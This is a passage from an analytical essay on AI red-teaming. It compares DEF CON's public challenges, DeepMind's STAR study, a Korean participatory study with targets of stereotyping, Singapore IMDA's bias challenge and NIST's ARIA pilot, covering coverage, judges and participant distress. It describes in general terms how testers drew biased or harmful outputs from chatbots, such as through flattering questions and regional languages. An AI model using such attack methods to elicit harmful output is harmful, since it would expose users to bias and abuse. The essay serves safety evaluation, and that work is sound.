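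Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, argued that public exercises capture more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. That is plausible, but no professional team seems to have attempted the same tasks in the same time, so the claim that the public found failures professionals would have missed is untested. The participants also weren't all lay people, since a hacker convention attracts security professionals.

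In 2024 the organisers of DEF CON's generative AI red-teaming challenge began asking people to find major flaws in one language model rather than one-off jailbreaks. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the change. A flaw had to be missing from the model card, a document that describes, among other things, what a model should be good at. Judging such a report requires comparing the model's behaviour with its documentation, as well as deciding whether a particular answer was bad. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* calls the new focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

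The 2024 rule rewarded people for finding something new, so the exercise came closer to measuring coverage. But experts didn't necessarily miss a flaw that isn't in the model card, because the developer's own testers may have known about it and left it out. A CSET research fellow also won the grand prize for the best single submission, so the best finding in a public contest can come from a specialist.

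### Steering people towards different harms

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to control coverage through the instructions. For Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's language model in January 2024. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements:

- the rule the model should break;
- how adversarial the person should be;
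- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information;
- a topic, which the person chose before starting;
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

Random combinations spread people across the possible harms and let the researchers compare failure rates for particular combinations afterwards. For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender made a significant difference on its own.

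Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with samples from three other sources: the 2023 DEF CON event, an earlier red-teaming exercise by Anthropic, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because an AI system behaved badly. They used software to sort all the conversations into 20 groups by content, then labelled the groups by hand. The shares below, calculated from their counts, combine some of those groups:

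| Subject of conversation | STAR | DEF CON | Anthropic | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender bias | 42% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Passwords and personal or financial data | Under 1% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Crime and malicious requests | 4% | 8% | 36% | 2% |
| Advice, software and images, or the model being unable to respond | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% |

The first row shows that people largely kept to the topics in their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions, which they say DEF CON and Anthropic used, don't produce broader coverage than structured ones. The DEF CON data are weak evidence for this because participants had 21 set tasks and privacy was an official subject. The tasks may explain why so many conversations were about passwords and personal data. Feffer and colleagues argue that coverage is a design decision, since the instructions limit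 which harms an exercise can reveal.

The last row matters more for an owner worried about ordinary customers. Almost half of the conversations users flagged were about subjects that hardly appeared in any of the three red-teaming exercises. Recruiting different attackers might not fix this, because people asked to attack a system seem to test different things from those that go wrong in normal use.

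The comparison is limited because the conversations involved different AI systems, and users may have flagged answers that were useless but harmless. The red-teaming samples also include conversations in which the model did nothing wrong, so the table compares the subjects people tested more than the failures they found. Participants in STAR couldn't upload documents, which may have kept them from testing some common uses.

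### Attackers and judges from the targeted group

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether belonging to a group helps people find or recognise harm to that group. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and non-members carried out the rest. Their success rates did not differ significantly, but members and non-members could still have found different stereotypes.

The difference between judges was larger. Members of the targeted group decided that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other judges (p < 0.01). For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). These separate figures are safer to use than the combined ones, because the paper gives the other judges' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Their rate was 41% for each rule, so the combined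 rate should also be about 41%.

Part of the difference could also come from the conversations. Only 17% of them had judges from both inside and outside the targeted group, so the two groups were often judging different conversations. Comparing judgments on only that 17% would be fairer, though it would leave less data.

The judges' written reasons suggest that insiders and outsiders differed in what they objected to, as well as in how strict they were. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as a claim that some group is naturally good at mathematics. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something prejudiced and the model failed to challenge it. Replacing either group with the other would therefore miss some failures and catch others. When two judges differed by at least two points on the four-point scale, a third read both explanations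 before giving a verdict, so the researchers had a record of these disagreements.

None of this compares lay people with professional red-teamers. Judges with medical or fact-checking experience assessed the conversations in those fields, but no lay group judged the same conversations. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that specialist attackers may find such structured instructions restrictive, so a comparison of lay people and experts under STAR's rules might understate what experts can find.

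### Red-teaming by people who face the stereotype

In South Korea, people often look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with this background to test chatbots for the stereotype. After a 20-minute introduction, participants had 45 minutes to attack a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. They could use prompt templates, and they judged the results of their own attacks.

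Participants made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes (63%), 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. Success rates for different kinds of prompt ranged from 44% to 100%, but the two kinds that always worked were tried only six and nine times. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better attackers, or they may have counted answers as successes that others would have accepted.

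Participants drew on discrimination they had experienced or seen. One based a scenario on hearing that parents prefer tutors from prestigious universities. Several believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such searching questions, but no outsiders did the task, so this is also untested. In STAR, the nearest comparison, insiders attacked no more successfully than outsiders. But STAR's attackers dealt with race and gender, and outsiders may know less about stereotypes based on where somebody went to university than about those.

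The failures insiders will notice are also hard to predict. Kim and colleagues' participants often objected when a chatbot failed to reject a prejudiced remark, an objection more typical of outsiders in STAR. They also objected to answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. A judge who had never faced the stereotype might have thought that was good advice.

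The work was hard on participants. Their distress rose significantly, by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, and their negative emotions rose by about the same amount. They also became more conscious of stigma and less positive about their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20, although they had excluded seven applicants whose screening questionnaires suggested a risk of renewed trauma.

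There was no control group, so some of the distress may have come from the unfamiliar and demanding task. Participants also valued the work. Many felt they were helping to protect others, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short. Still, organisers need a good reason to ask people to provoke insults against themselves, and a higher success rate would be a weak reason if outsiders can match it. If outsiders wrote the attacks, participants would not have to draw on painful memories, though anyone who judged the answers would still have to read them.

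### Local knowledge in Singapore's challenge

In IMDA's 2024 challenge, the experts started from a list of biases based on a benchmark for the United States, then voted on the most important ones in their own countries. Experts from India added caste, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. The organisers also created a category for biases unique to one country, which accounted for 9.5% of the experts' accepted submissions. A team working from the original list could have missed many of these biases.

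Some failures were visible only to people with the right knowledge. The Thai participants gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom that usually describes an experienced person, and the model repeated it. A professional red-teamer who didn't know Thai would have had no reason to object. IMDA also found that flattering questions, such as which province has the prettiest people, were particularly good at producing bias. This fits the insiders' concern in STAR about positive stereotypes.

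Judges accepted a larger share of the experts' submissions in regional languages (67.2%) than in English (49.2%). IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards may work less well in other languages. The gap could also partly reflect differences in the judges' strictness, because people affiliated with IMDA scored the English submissions, while each country had its own judge for the regional language.

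This is evidence for the value of local knowledge, but that knowledge came from experts in language and culture. IMDA's quantitative analysis by type of bias uses data from the experts' event, so it can't show whether the online participants found different biases or more of the same ones. Neither event included a professional red team with the same task and time. The 2026 challenge doesn't provide these comparisons because IMDA changed its subject to data leakage.

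### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

NIST came closer to testing ordinary use in a pilot of its ARIA programme, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: learning about a television series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning travel. An application could break its rules by giving prohibited information or by withholding information it should have given. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, while field testers used them as they might at home, for example to plan a meal that suited their diet.

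NIST (2025) published example scores for one application in each scenario. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

| | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, red-teamers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall, field testers | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Broken rules, red-teamers | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Broken rules, field testers | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Red-teaming produced higher scores for broken rules in all three scenarios, as expected when people are trying to break them. But the television application had a higher overall score in field testing. The field testers' questionnaire answers help explain why. They gave a risk score of 0 for spoilers but 5 each for unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying information. The application seems to have avoided spoilers but given people less help than they wanted.

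A developer who looked only at broken rules would have missed that problem. But the two groups had different instructions and questionnaires, so the result doesn't show that lay people noticed something experts couldn't see. NIST asked field testers whether the information was complete, but didn't ask red-teamers. The pilot therefore compares two ways of using an application more than two levels of skill.

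In a separate ARIA exercise in October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. No lay group attacked the same systems for the same length of time, so the result can't show which failures needed expertise to find.

The example scores can't rank the applications because each score comes from a different task, and NIST warns against comparing them. If several applications were tested in the same scenario, researchers could compare the red-teamers' and field testers' rankings as well as their lists of distinct failures. Giving some specialists the field testers' instructions would help separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. NIST's planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, published in September 2026,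 could help other organisations run such a comparison.
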